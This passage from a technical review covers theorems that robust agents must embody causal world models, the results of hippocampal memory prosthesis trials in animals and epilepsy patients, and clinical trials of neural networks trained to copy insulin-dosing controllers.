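The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. In the hospital example, suppose that treating a patient who has the disease scores 7 points, treating one who doesn't scores −3, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Treatment is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 30%.

A doctor has to make one decision for a whole ward without seeing any test results. Colleagues have made the marker present in a randomly chosen share *q* of the patients and cured the disease in the rest. The doctor knows *q*, but not which intervention each patient received.

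1. Let *a* be the chance that a patient has the disease after someone forces the marker on. The chance that a random patient on the ward has it is *q* × *a*.
2. The best decision switches to treating everyone when *q* × *a* passes 30%.
3. If the disease causes the marker, *a* is 50% and the switch comes at *q* = 60%. If the marker causes the disease, *a* is 90% and the switch comes at about *q* = 33%.
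4. An observer can therefore vary *q*, note where the doctor's decision switches, and calculate *a* as 30% divided by that value of *q*.

The observer learns the direction of causation without asking the doctor about causes. The method also works if the doctor makes small mistakes. If the disease causes the marker and the doctor's regret is at most 0.1 points per patient, the switch will come between 58% and 62%. The observer's estimate of *a* will then be between 48% and 52%, which is far from 90%.

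### How far the theorem reaches

Most control tasks fall outside the theorem, because a controller's actions change the situation that determines its score. This rules out robots, cars and implants in a closed loop. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the restriction. A follow-up that *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites reports such an extension, as its title states: *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. (Mediation here means that the decision influences the score through the environment.)

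The set of changes is also enormous, because it includes every local intervention on every variable that matters and every mixture of these interventions. No real device is likely to cope with all of them, and nobody could test it on all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, though less.

The theorem implies almost nothing about an imitator that stays within a narrow range of conditions. A device that infers the disease from the marker will be right 90% of the time, whichever causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with either. The lack of a causal model does show that at least one change in that enormous set would lead the device to decide badly, but not that the device is unsafe where people actually use it. The builders would still have to find out which change that is and how likely it is.

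This may also explain how the network trained on planetary orbits could predict orbits in new solar systems without having learned a sensible law of gravity. The new systems obeyed the same law as the old ones, so the network never had to predict what would happen under a different law.

Richens and Everitt proved that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but not that any part of the agent represents causes, which is what people usually mean by an internal model. In principle, a vast table listing a good decision for every intervention would satisfy the theorem to a close approximation.

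### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the state of their environment. The agents' goals vary, but the environment's rules stay the same. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state in full.

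Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent if, for every goal of up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then estimate every transition probability *P* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

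The proof again depends on where a choice switches. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. An observer asks the robot to push the door 100 times. Before it starts, the robot must choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most *k* times or more than *k* times. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. By trying every *k*, the observer finds that the choice switches near 70, and estimates from this that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

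For this door, with δ = 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when *n* = 101 and about 2 when *n* = 1,001. But the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a breakdown, the bound for *n* = 101 is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent could meet the standard for competence while treating the breakdown as impossible.

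Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. Even so, the average error of the recovered models fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered longer goals.

They also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals due on the next step without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. A cloned policy that performs only one task is even further from the theorem's conditions, because nobody can give it other goals.

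An agent needs less causal knowledge to be good at many goals than to cope with changed environments. If a disease and its marker change together at each step, the agent can plan using the probability of each combination, without knowing which causes the other. It could excel at every goal and still fail when somebody else switches the marker on.

### Extensions and partial versions

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is too strong for real agents. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that if an agent is less than optimal and decides only from its current state and goal, then for any performance level you choose, some sufficiently long goal will reduce its relative performance below that level. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound when a task is repeated. An agent that succeeds at a task 99% as often as the best possible agent would succeed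 only about 37% as often at completing it 100 times in a row.

Lu and colleagues instead check an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For the stiff door, with *n* = 101 and δ = 10% on these goals, their bound on the error is about 3 percentage points rather than 7. This suits a device that must be reliable at only a few critical steps. However, their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true transition probability, so builders can't use it if they don't know how that part of the environment works.

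*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, and allows agents that act partly at random and do not see everything. Agents are tested with bets on what will follow a given series of actions. An agent that does well on average must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds are not close to even. Its memory must also distinguish situations that look the same now but call for opposite, confident bets. For instance, two patients may have identical symptoms today, but only one has had a drug that makes a relapse very likely.

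An agent will take a simple bet on an event whether it thinks the probability is 60% or 90%, so the bet doesn't reveal which probability it assigns. Nayebi showed that an observer can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying the lottery's odds.

Several other 2026 papers extend the work on general agents. Nayebi writes that Harwood and colleagues, and Khetarpal and colleagues, still assume that the agent observes everything, while Cifuentes relaxes this but assumes that goals are fully observed.

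Even a perfect record of what happens after each action leaves some causal questions open. Suppose that half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone else. Nayebi uses an abstract version of this example to show that the theorems do not extend to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. An agent could therefore score well on every test of this kind without knowing whom its actions harm.

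Nayebi also stresses that an agent needs to keep only the distinctions its tests reward, so a good average score is not evidence that the agent models anything the tests left out.

### What a copy inherits

For a copy, these theorems concern the environment it acts in, not the mechanism of its source. A robust copy of a human driver would need something equivalent to a causal model of roads and cars, but not a model of the driver's brain.

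The theorems don't require the builders to understand anything, either. Richens and Everitt even suggest that people could gain understanding afterwards, by extracting a causal model from a controller that is already robust. They mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures accurately but, according to research they cite, has not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. But their method requires people to list the relevant variables, specify interventions on them, and know how to score the decisions. This might be feasible for a hospital ward, but nobody can yet do it for the signals that a hippocampal implant handles.

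A copy of a robust source may inherit the source's causal model. The theorems depend only on decisions, so if the copy matches the source under all the relevant changes, its decisions contain the same causal information. Matching the source on ordinary recordings is not enough. Suppose the doctors in the hospital example know that the disease causes the marker. They would ignore the marker on the ward with the drug, but on the old wards they treat patients who have it, just as doctors who don't know the cause would. An imitator fitted only to the old wards therefore can't learn how the two groups of doctors differ.

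Builders could improve an imitator's chances of coping with change by recording the same doctors on wards with many different drugs and including the drug among the imitator's inputs. In distillation, they could check that the teacher copes with hypothetical changes, then give it descriptions of thousands of them and record its answers. Researchers have far less freedom to vary the conditions for a patient's hippocampus.

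## Experiments with hippocampal memory prostheses

Researchers at USC and Wake Forest have tested devices that copy the step from CA3 to CA1 in rats, monkeys and epilepsy patients. Several of these devices improved memory, but almost every test used the same task during which the recordings had been made.

### How the MIMO model works

The MIMO model is a set of smaller models, one for each recorded CA1 neuron. Every 2 milliseconds, each of them predicts from the spikes of the recorded CA3 neurons whether its own CA1 neuron will fire. In the version that Song and colleagues describe, this takes six steps:

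1. Electrodes record the CA3 neurons. The input *xₙ*(*t*) is 1 if neuron *n* fires in time bin *t*, and 0 if it doesn't.
2. The model turns past spikes into a potential, *u*, which measures how strongly the inputs push the CA1 neuron towards firing:

   *u*(*t*) = *k*₀ + Σₙ Σ *k*₁⁽ⁿ⁾(τ) *xₙ*(*t*−τ) + Σₙ ΣΣ *k*₂⁽ⁿ⁾(τ₁, τ₂) *xₙ*(*t*−τ₁) *xₙ*(*t*−τ₂)

The functions *k* are Volterra kernels, which weight past inputs from CA3 to give the potential *u* in a CA1 neuron. The constant *k*₀ is the value of *u* when there is no input. The first-order kernel *k*₁(τ) is the effect of a single spike that arrived a time τ ago, and the second-order kernel *k*₂(τ₁, τ₂) is the extra effect of two spikes from the same neuron. Another kernel, *h*, gives the feedback *a* from the CA1 neuron's own earlier spikes. The model also adds random noise, ε, because real neurons don't always respond to the same input in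 the same way. If *u* + *a* + ε reaches a threshold θ, the model predicts a spike. A stimulator then delivers electrical pulses to CA1 in the predicted pattern. In rats, this happened about 50 milliseconds after the CA3 recording.

Suppose, with invented numbers and no noise, that a CA3 neuron fired 30 milliseconds ago and again 10 milliseconds ago. The older spike adds 1 to the potential and the newer one adds 3. The second-order kernel adds 2 because the spikes came close together, for a total of 6. With a threshold of 5, the model predicts a spike in the CA1 neuron. But if that neuron fired 4 milliseconds ago and the feedback subtracts 2, the total is 4 and the model predicts no spike.

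This model is only partly a black box. Its equations include several facts known from physiology. Signals run from CA3 to CA1, a neuron fires when its potential crosses a threshold, and its own recent spikes affect whether it fires again. The effect of an incoming spike can also depend on the spikes just before it. The strength and timing of each CA3 neuron's effect on each CA1 neuron come from the recordings. The equations do not represent what a pattern of spikes means or why the hippocampus transforms it in this way.

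Fitting the kernels is hard because the model uses the last two seconds of each input, or about 1,000 time bins. Each input would need about 1,000 first-order weights and 500,000 second-order ones, but a session with a rat gives only about 100 successful trials. Song and colleagues reduce the number of weights by building each kernel from a small set of standard curves. They also penalise the fit for each input it uses, which removes inputs that contribute little.

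Their version leaves out any extra effect that two spikes from different CA3 neurons have together. It also has no input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. *Advances in neuroprostheses* explains that this region also sends signals to CA1. If those signals changed while CA3's firing stayed the same, healthy tissue might respond differently, but the model's output would stay the same.

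### Testing the fit

Researchers usually test the model's fit using the timing of spikes. The model gives a probability of firing at each moment, and researchers add up these probabilities over each gap between two real spikes. If the model is right, the sums follow a known distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far the sums depart from it.

A model that passes this test can reproduce the signal, but the signal may not help anyone remember. Song and colleagues point out that a perfectly predicted signal may contain no information about the memory, while a less accurate one may contain enough.

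They therefore also tested the content of the signal. In two rats, they trained a decoder to tell from the real CA1 spikes whether the rat had pressed the left or right lever. They then gave the same decoder the spikes the MIMO model had predicted. The decoder was right on 91% of trials for one rat and 87.5% for the other, compared with 100% and 91.3% for the real spikes. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

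The team had recorded only 17 to 19 of the roughly 420,000 main neurons in a rat's CA1. They suggest that so few were enough because a large share of the neurons carry the same information about the lever. But a choice between two levers exercises the circuit very little and provides far less varied input than persistence of excitation requires. Song and colleagues expect that a practical device, which would have to handle many memories, will need more electrodes and a more powerful model.

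Their earlier results also show that stimulation may not improve memory even when the model predicts firing accurately. The model predicted CA1 firing accurately both when the rats first pressed a lever and when they later chose between the two levers, but stimulation improved memory only when the team applied it at the first press.

### Rats

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes the task used in most of the rat experiments. A rat presses whichever lever appears, goes to the opposite wall and pokes its nose into a lighted device until a delay ends. Both levers then appear, and the rat has to press the one it didn't press before. Accuracy falls as the delay gets longer.

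In 2011, Berger's team used a drug to block transmission between neurons in the hippocampus, which made rats worse at this task. Stimulating CA1 with patterns from the MIMO model restored much of their performance. Of the experiments in this section, this comes closest to testing a replacement for a broken circuit. But researchers who use a drug can record the working circuit first, and the patients who most need a device don't have a working circuit to record.

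The patterns also improved the memory of nine trained rats without the drug, at delays of up to a minute. Two controls suggest that the pattern and its timing both mattered. The same pulses had no significant effect when they began three seconds after the lever press. When the team scrambled the model's coefficients, the resulting stimulation didn't help and sometimes made performance worse.

The 2013 experiment tested whether a pattern from one brain would work in another. Six "donor" rats were fully trained on the task. Five "recipient" rats had learned to choose the lever opposite the first one, but had never needed to remember the first one for longer than the one to three seconds it took to cross the chamber and back.

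A donor and a recipient worked in separate chambers, where the same lever appeared at the same time. When CA3 firing indicated that the donor was encoding the lever well, the equipment stimulated the recipient's CA1 with the pattern predicted for the donor's CA1. The recipient then faced a delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds. For comparison, the recipient received no stimulation on half of the delayed trials.

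All five recipients did better with stimulation, although not as well as fully trained rats. When one recipient received patterns from two different donors, the patterns were similar and so were the improvements. The experiment tested stimulation outside the recorded conditions, because the recordings came from a different brain. The results give some support to Berger's argument that anatomy limits how any hippocampus can transform a signal.

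Patterns derived from the recipients' own brains did not help. Perhaps a rat that has never had to remember a lever over a delay doesn't yet produce a useful pattern.

The experiment doesn't show that the donor's pattern carried information about which lever to remember. The recipient had just pressed the same lever as the donor, so a signal that strengthened whatever the recipient was already encoding would also have helped. The team could have distinguished these explanations by sending a left-lever pattern to a rat that had just pressed the right lever. Their listed controls include scrambled patterns, late patterns and the recipient's own patterns, but not this test.

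### Monkeys and the first human trial

The monkey experiments used a harder task. Discover's *Augmenting Memory with a Neuroprosthesis* describes four rhesus macaques that had to remember the position and shape of an icon for up to 40 seconds, then pick it out of a line-up. The monkeys made many mistakes without the implant and did better with it. Another monkey study, *Distributed encoding of spatial and object categories in primate hippocampal microcircuits*, reports that MIMO stimulation strengthened the encoding of both location and object features. So the method can work for more than a choice between two levers, but the researchers tested their models on the same task they had fitted them to.

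Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the first trial in people, which involved eight epilepsy patients. In one test, they saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and picked it out of four or five images after a short delay. In the other, they had to recognise distinctive photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them. The team built the stimulation patterns from recordings of correct responses.

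Memory improved by 37% in the first test and 35% in the second, relative to the patients' performance without stimulation. Someone who recognised 60 out of 100 photographs would therefore recognise 81 after a 35% improvement, not 95. Random stimulation gave results similar to or worse than no stimulation, so the benefit didn't come from the electricity alone.

The device in this trial added to the signals that the patients' own CA3 neurons were still sending to CA1, so the trial did not test a replacement for the hippocampus. Robert Hampson, who led the study, described the result as "a boost" to memory.

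It is also unclear how much the device computed in real time. Wake Forest's announcement describes the team playing a code back to the patients, but Roeder and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the MIMO model calculated its patterns in real time. If the team replayed fixed patterns, the trial did not test real-time imitation.

### Patients with brain injuries

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed data from 25 epilepsy patients from the same pool as the 2018 trial. Some had received MIMO stimulation, some had received the memory decoding model's fixed patterns, and four had received both in separate sessions.

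Each method had its own control. For the MIMO model, this was a random pattern. For the fixed patterns, it was a pattern for the wrong category, such as the building pattern while the patient looked at a plant. The average share of pictures that patients recognised was:

| Method and patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, impaired memory (5) | 55% | 73% | 40% |
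| MIMO, normal memory (6) | 77% | 88% | 73% |
| Fixed, impaired memory (9) | 65% | 78% | 64% |
| Fixed, normal memory (10) | 71% | 81% | 74% |

The MIMO results are encouraging, but they also show how much harm a wrong pattern might do. In patients with impaired memory, random stimulation lowered recognition by about 15 percentage points, nearly as much as the model's pattern raised it. If such a device goes wrong, it may therefore do the most harm to these patients, who also have the most to gain from it.

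The study's numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers sorted patients by brain injury only after the tests, though they scored the results before learning the patients' medical histories. Their conclusion that stimulation helped most in patients with both a traumatic brain injury and impaired memory is based on three people. The participant list shows 13 patients who received MIMO stimulation and 15 who received fixed patterns, but the results cover 11 and 19.

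The researchers also left one category, buildings, out of the analysis because fixed patterns had consistently lowered performance on it. They suspected that the category was badly designed, since it included houses, bridges and arenas. That may be true, but the fixed-pattern averages in the table exclude the kind of picture on which the method did worst, and a person with an implant would still see buildings in daily life.

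### Fixed patterns for five kinds of picture

The 2024 study by Roeder and colleagues examined the fixed patterns in more detail and included buildings. Twelve of its 14 patients also appear in the 2022 paper, so the two studies are not independent.

The team recorded each patient on the second day after surgery, during 150 trials in which the patient touched a picture on a screen, waited a few seconds, and then picked it out of four. For each category of picture, such as animals, they found the associated firing pattern and removed any parts it shared with the patterns for other categories. The remaining pattern was meant to be specific to that category.

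In a later session, patients did the same task with stimulation on some trials. The task was meant to make patients pay attention to the pictures. It was too easy to test memory, as patients typically made no more than two errors in 150 trials. The memory test began 15 to 20 minutes later. Patients saw three pictures at a time and rated how familiar each one was. An answer counted as correct if the patient rated the original picture at least 3 out of 5 and rated neither of the others higher.

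The design compared four conditions:

- In matched trials, the pattern belonged to the same category as the picture.
- In mismatched trials, it belonged to one of the other four categories.
- In random trials, which only the first five patients received, the pattern was arbitrary.
- In the remaining trials, there was no stimulation.

Random stimulation lowered performance in all five patients who received it. The team then stopped using it because the result agreed with the 2018 trial.

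For the other conditions, the researchers analysed each combination of patient and category separately. Fourteen patients and five categories make 70 combinations, but three had too few trials, which left 67. Compared with no stimulation, the results were:

| | Matched pattern | Mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Memory significantly better | 9 | 7 |
| Memory significantly worse | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 53 | 51 |

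Across all categories combined, matched patterns significantly improved memory in three patients and worsened it in four. Combining the categories can hide effects within one of them. For example, one patient improved overall but got significantly worse at remembering plants.

The best results came from six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. They had all nine of the improvements from matched patterns and only two of the five declines. Roeder and colleagues concluded that the method might suit such patients once its patterns are more accurate. However, one patient had four of the nine improvements.

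Some of the paper's percentages don't match these counts. Nine improvements and five declines make 14 significant changes, or 20.9% of 67, which is the figure in the results section. The abstract and discussion give 22.4%, which would be 15 changes. According to the discussion, all but one of the improvements occurred in the group of six, which would fit a tenth improvement that the results section doesn't include. For that group alone, the paper gives both 37.9%, which is 11 out of 29, and 39.7%, which matches no whole number of combinations and may be a typing error. These discrepancies don't change the overall conclusion, but anyone quoting the abstract would slightly overstate the effect.

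### How many changes chance would produce

If stimulation did nothing, 67 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 3.4 significant results by chance, split roughly equally between improvements and declines. The paper's text doesn't state the threshold for these tests. At 2.5%, which the team used elsewhere, chance would produce about 1.7, and at 10% about 6.7.

The matched patterns produced 14 significant changes and the mismatched ones 16, so stimulation probably did affect memory. But each test used very little data. On average, a patient had six to seven matched trials per category, about six mismatched ones, and ten or eleven without stimulation. Roeder and colleagues estimated the statistical power at about 10%, compared with the 80% researchers usually aim for. At that power, a test would detect a real effect of the size they assumed only about one time in ten.

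If every combination had a real effect of that size, about seven of the 67 tests would be significant. The team found twice as many, so either some effects were much larger than they assumed or the tests produced too many false positives. The second is quite possible, because the chi-squared tests they used are unreliable with so few trials.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. At 10% power and a 5% threshold, an estimated effect has to be about three times the true effect to count as significant. The size of the improvement in any one combination may therefore be overstated.

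The small numbers also make harm easier to detect than benefit in people with good memories. Suppose a patient recognises 8 of 11 pictures without stimulation. In a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, recognising all 6 pictures in the matched trials would not be a significant improvement, but recognising only 1 of the 6 would be a significant decline. Roeder and colleagues calculated their tests somewhat differently, but a perfect score limits the improvement that any method can detect. This may partly explain why none of the patients with intact memory showed a significant improvement in any category from matched patterns.

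The researchers explain that higher statistical power would have required more than ten times as many trials, which they could not run in a hospital without exhausting the patients.

### What the mismatched patterns revealed

Without the mismatched trials, the study would have looked like a modest success for category-specific memory codes, because matched patterns improved memory more often than they impaired it, and random patterns made it worse. Readers would naturally have concluded that the animal pattern helped people remember animals because it contained information about animals.

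That conclusion doesn't follow, because a random pattern differs from a matched one in many ways. The matched pattern comes from the patient's own brain activity, and in some categories its pulses come in clusters about four times a second, close to a natural rhythm of the hippocampus. Either feature might help memory without conveying anything about animals. A mismatched pattern comes from the same patient and method but belongs to another category. If the benefit depends on the category, mismatched patterns should not provide it.

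They improved memory in seven combinations, compared with nine for matched patterns. They also caused more declines, as the researchers had expected. But if the 30 significant results were independent, chance alone would produce at least this large a difference in the balance of improvements and declines about 30% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that choosing the right category matters.

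Roeder and colleagues conclude that the patterns were less specific to their categories than they had intended. Pictures from different categories can share colours or backgrounds such as grass and sky, so a "plant" pattern might partly reflect the colour green. Patients may also notice different things in the same picture, with one attending mainly to a penguin and another to the iceberg it is on. The category labels came from healthy volunteers, not from the patients whose brain activity the team recorded.

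Their explanation is plausible, but in 2022 Roeder and colleagues suggested another, that low-frequency stimulation might itself help people whose memory is not impaired. In two such patients with a history of repeated mild head injuries, mismatched patterns raised recognition from 81% to 92%, while matched patterns raised it to 91%.

A third possibility is that both kinds of pattern appeared to help because a patient happened to do badly on the unstimulated trials. The matched and mismatched results for each combination share the same ten or so of these trials. The mismatch control casts doubt on the simple interpretation but can't distinguish among these alternatives.

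If the patterns have a general effect on memory, a device might not need to identify what the patient is looking at. If they are partly specific, a device that picks the wrong pattern could make the patient more likely to forget. A model's accuracy in reproducing recorded spikes can't show which is the case, because the model can reproduce the firing that accompanies pictures of plants whether that firing represents plants, the colour green or a state of attention.

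### How far the human evidence reaches

In their August 2026 review, Mo and colleagues treat the 2018 result as proof of concept and write that its generality "remains to be established" for larger groups, other brain targets and other tasks. They count eight people who have tried MIMO stimulation, omitting the additional patients in the 2022 paper. Including those patients would not change the judgement much, since they had the same condition and did much the same task. Mo and colleagues also argue that Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and other disorders affect memory in different ways, so no single design will suit everyone.

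Since their 2024 study, the USC and Wake Forest researchers have published *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (She, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which presents an interpretable model for decoding categories of visual memory from human neurons. Inspecting such a model might help researchers find out whether a pattern depends on plants or on green backgrounds. Only a stimulation trial with mismatched patterns could show whether the answer makes a difference to patients.

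The human trials were also much shorter than the life of an implant. In the 2022 study, the team recorded patients two days after surgery and stimulated them the day before surgeons removed the electrodes, so the trials provide no evidence about how well a model works after months of drift.

In the test sessions, a computer showed each picture, so it could start four seconds of stimulation exactly when the patient needed to form a memory. A permanent device would have to detect such moments without this cue, for example when somebody is about to mention where they left the keys. Delaying the pulses by three seconds removed the benefit in rats, so a device that misjudges the moment may be useless even if its stimulation patterns are perfect.

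In eight of the 14 patients in the 2024 study, seizures began in the hippocampus itself, so their recordings came from tissue that was at least partly diseased. A faithful model of that tissue could reproduce some of its faults. Using only successful trials, as the 2018 team did, may reduce this problem but can't remove faults that were present even when the patient remembered correctly.

Finally, stimulation may change the brain in ways that these tests were not designed to measure. Deadwyler and colleagues stimulated five rats on 25 to 30 trials per session for 15 sessions. The rats gradually improved even on trials without stimulation and did better than rats that had never been stimulated. They also found that CA3 signals produced a stronger response in CA1 after sessions with stimulation than after sessions without it.

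This improvement was welcome in the lever task, but it means the device altered the circuit it was fitted to imitate. After months of use, a patient's hippocampus might no longer transform signals as it did when the builders recorded it. Stronger connections between CA3 and CA1 might also affect memories unrelated to the task. The tests in patients could not detect this, because they covered only pictures from the same session. The scoring also did not distinguish forgetting a picture from wrongly recognising a new one, so it could not separate an implant that sometimes made unfamiliar things seem familiar from one that sometimes failed to help.

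## Trials of copied insulin controllers and brain-computer decoders

Researchers at the University of Virginia trained neural networks to copy an insulin-dosing program that they had designed themselves. They tested the copies on people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The copies have done well, but only in small trials. Brain-computer decoders, which turn neural signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, are harder to check, because researchers know what the user wants to do only when they have set the task.

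### How an automated insulin system picks a dose

An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor, a pump and a control algorithm. The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Insulin also takes 10 to 15 minutes to start acting after the pump delivers it, and it peaks after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). An algorithm that only reacts to high readings will often deliver insulin late, and it can't remove insulin already in the body.

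Model predictive control deals with these delays by simulating the patient. Each time a new reading arrives, the program does the following:

1. It estimates the patient's current state from recent readings and doses, including how much earlier insulin is still working.
2. It simulates the patient's glucose over the next few hours under different series of doses.
3. It picks the series that keeps glucose closest to a target.
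4. It delivers only the first dose in that series, then repeats the process at the next reading.

In a simple version, step 3 means choosing doses *u₁*, *u₂*, … to minimise

Σ (*Gₖ* − *G\**)² + λ Σ *uₖ*²

where *Gₖ* is the predicted glucose at future step *k*, *G\** is the target, and λ sets how strongly the program avoids large doses. The predictions come from equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin. BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes the Virginia program as based on a differential-equation model of human metabolism in diabetes.

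As an invented example, suppose the equations predict a glucose of 190 mg/dL in three hours without more insulin. The target is 110, and in the equations each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, so the program gives two units. But if the patient has been exercising and each unit now lowers glucose by 60, two units will bring it down to 70, the usual threshold for low blood glucose. The program would detect the faster fall and cut later doses, but the insulin already given would keep lowering glucose.

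Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch between the equations and the patient as the method's main weakness. They also cite a randomised trial in which the method kept patients in the target range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a controller that only reacts to errors. A network that copied the program perfectly would have the same advantage and the same weakness, so after exercise it would give the same two units as the program.

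### Training a network to give the same doses

Model predictive control requires a lot of computation, which is a problem for a small pump. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia center that ran the trials, told Consultant360 that a neural network is faster because it is basically matrix multiplication.

To train a network to copy an insulin controller, builders record the controller's doses on many inputs and fit the network to them. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes two ways of choosing the inputs. Builders can sample them at random, or they can run the original controller in a closed loop and record the situations that arise. Much of a random sample may consist of combinations of glucose and insulin that no patient would ever have. Closed-loop runs are realistic, but if the original controller is good, they will include few situations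 that follow a bad dose. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) is devoted to a method for building optimised training datasets, which it applies to type 1 diabetes.

An imitator can work with less information than its source. *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) gave the original controller the full state of a simulated patient, which no sensor could measure in a real one, and trained a neural network to produce the same doses from ordinary measurements. In simulation, the network consistently did better than a standard controller that had to estimate the patient's state, including on virtual patients that differed from the one used in training.

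Chen and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty in each of the network's doses by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring the spread of its answers. They used this estimate to choose safer doses. The method resembles Goel and colleagues' validators, except that the system can respond to disagreement with a cautious dose instead of stopping. For an hour or two, too little insulin is usually safer than too much, because low glucose can make a person unconscious much faster than high glucose does serious damage.

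### Fifteen adults in a hotel

The first clinical trial compared the network with the program it copied. According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults used each controller for 20 hours at a hotel. The order was random, and the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, adds that the researchers kept meals and activities the same in both sessions.

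Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. Over 20 hours, the network would give about 17 fewer minutes in the target range and about one more minute below it. The network needed about one-sixth as much computation as the original.

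The researchers also gave both controllers identical inputs, and their recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Even if every difference had been in the same direction, the total would have been about 0.7 units a day, and most adults with type 1 diabetes use tens of units. This test measured how closely the network matched the original controller on recorded inputs. The hotel sessions tested the network in a closed loop, where its errors could have compounded as the racing kart's did, but they showed no sign of doing so.

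Feedback probably helped. If a network that faithfully copies the original controller gives slightly too much insulin, glucose falls, the sensor detects the fall, and the network then gives less.

The trial covered a narrow range of patients and conditions, however. According to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, it excluded anyone who was pregnant, had an HbA1c (a measure of average glucose over recent months) above 9%, or had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the previous year. All participants already used Control-IQ, a commercial system that grew out of the same center's work, so the trial left out people who had tried such a system and given up on it. Staff supervised the sessions. The trial was also too small, according to the entry, to test formally whether the network was no worse than the original.

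### The miniature network

A later system, AIDANET, is designed so that users don't have to announce meals. Its miniature version takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, so that it can run on existing pump hardware. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested it on six adults, who used it for a week in their daily lives and used their usual systems for another week. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* shows that they first used it for about 36 hours in a hotel, and that researchers monitored them remotely at home.

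Glucose was in the target range 66.4% of the time with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care, or about 23 and 13 minutes a day. With six participants, either difference could easily be due to chance. There were no serious adverse events. Because the trial used the participants' usual systems as the comparison, these figures can't show whether the miniature network did as well as the program it replaced.

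Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that, in a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original controller's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

Both results are good, but they are easy to overinterpret. A pump that gives a small dose every five minutes gives 288 a day, and 1% of those is about three. Those three could be wrong by any amount without changing the 99% figure. Perfect agreement below 70 may be less important than it sounds, because at that level both controllers may be giving no insulin, which is easy to copy. Insulin peaks after one to two hours, so the dose that causes a low usually comes while glucose is still normal or high. A more useful safety measure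 would be the largest overdose, relative to the original controller, in the two hours before each low.

*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, describes a later, larger trial in which 34 people aged 14 and over used AIDANET for five days in a hotel and seven at home without announcing meals. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL, compared with 177.9 on their usual systems, and time below range was no worse by the trial's criterion. *Fully Closed Loop At Home (FCL@Home)*, apparently ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the same trial, describes a plan for half the participants to have an HbA1c between 8% and 12%, which included people whom the first trial would have excluded.

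UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* describes a trial in younger children. Clinical Trials Finder's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm* lists a trial of 40 adults that began in September 2025. That trial has two four-week phases, according to TrialX's *AIDANET At Home Study*.

### What small trials can miss

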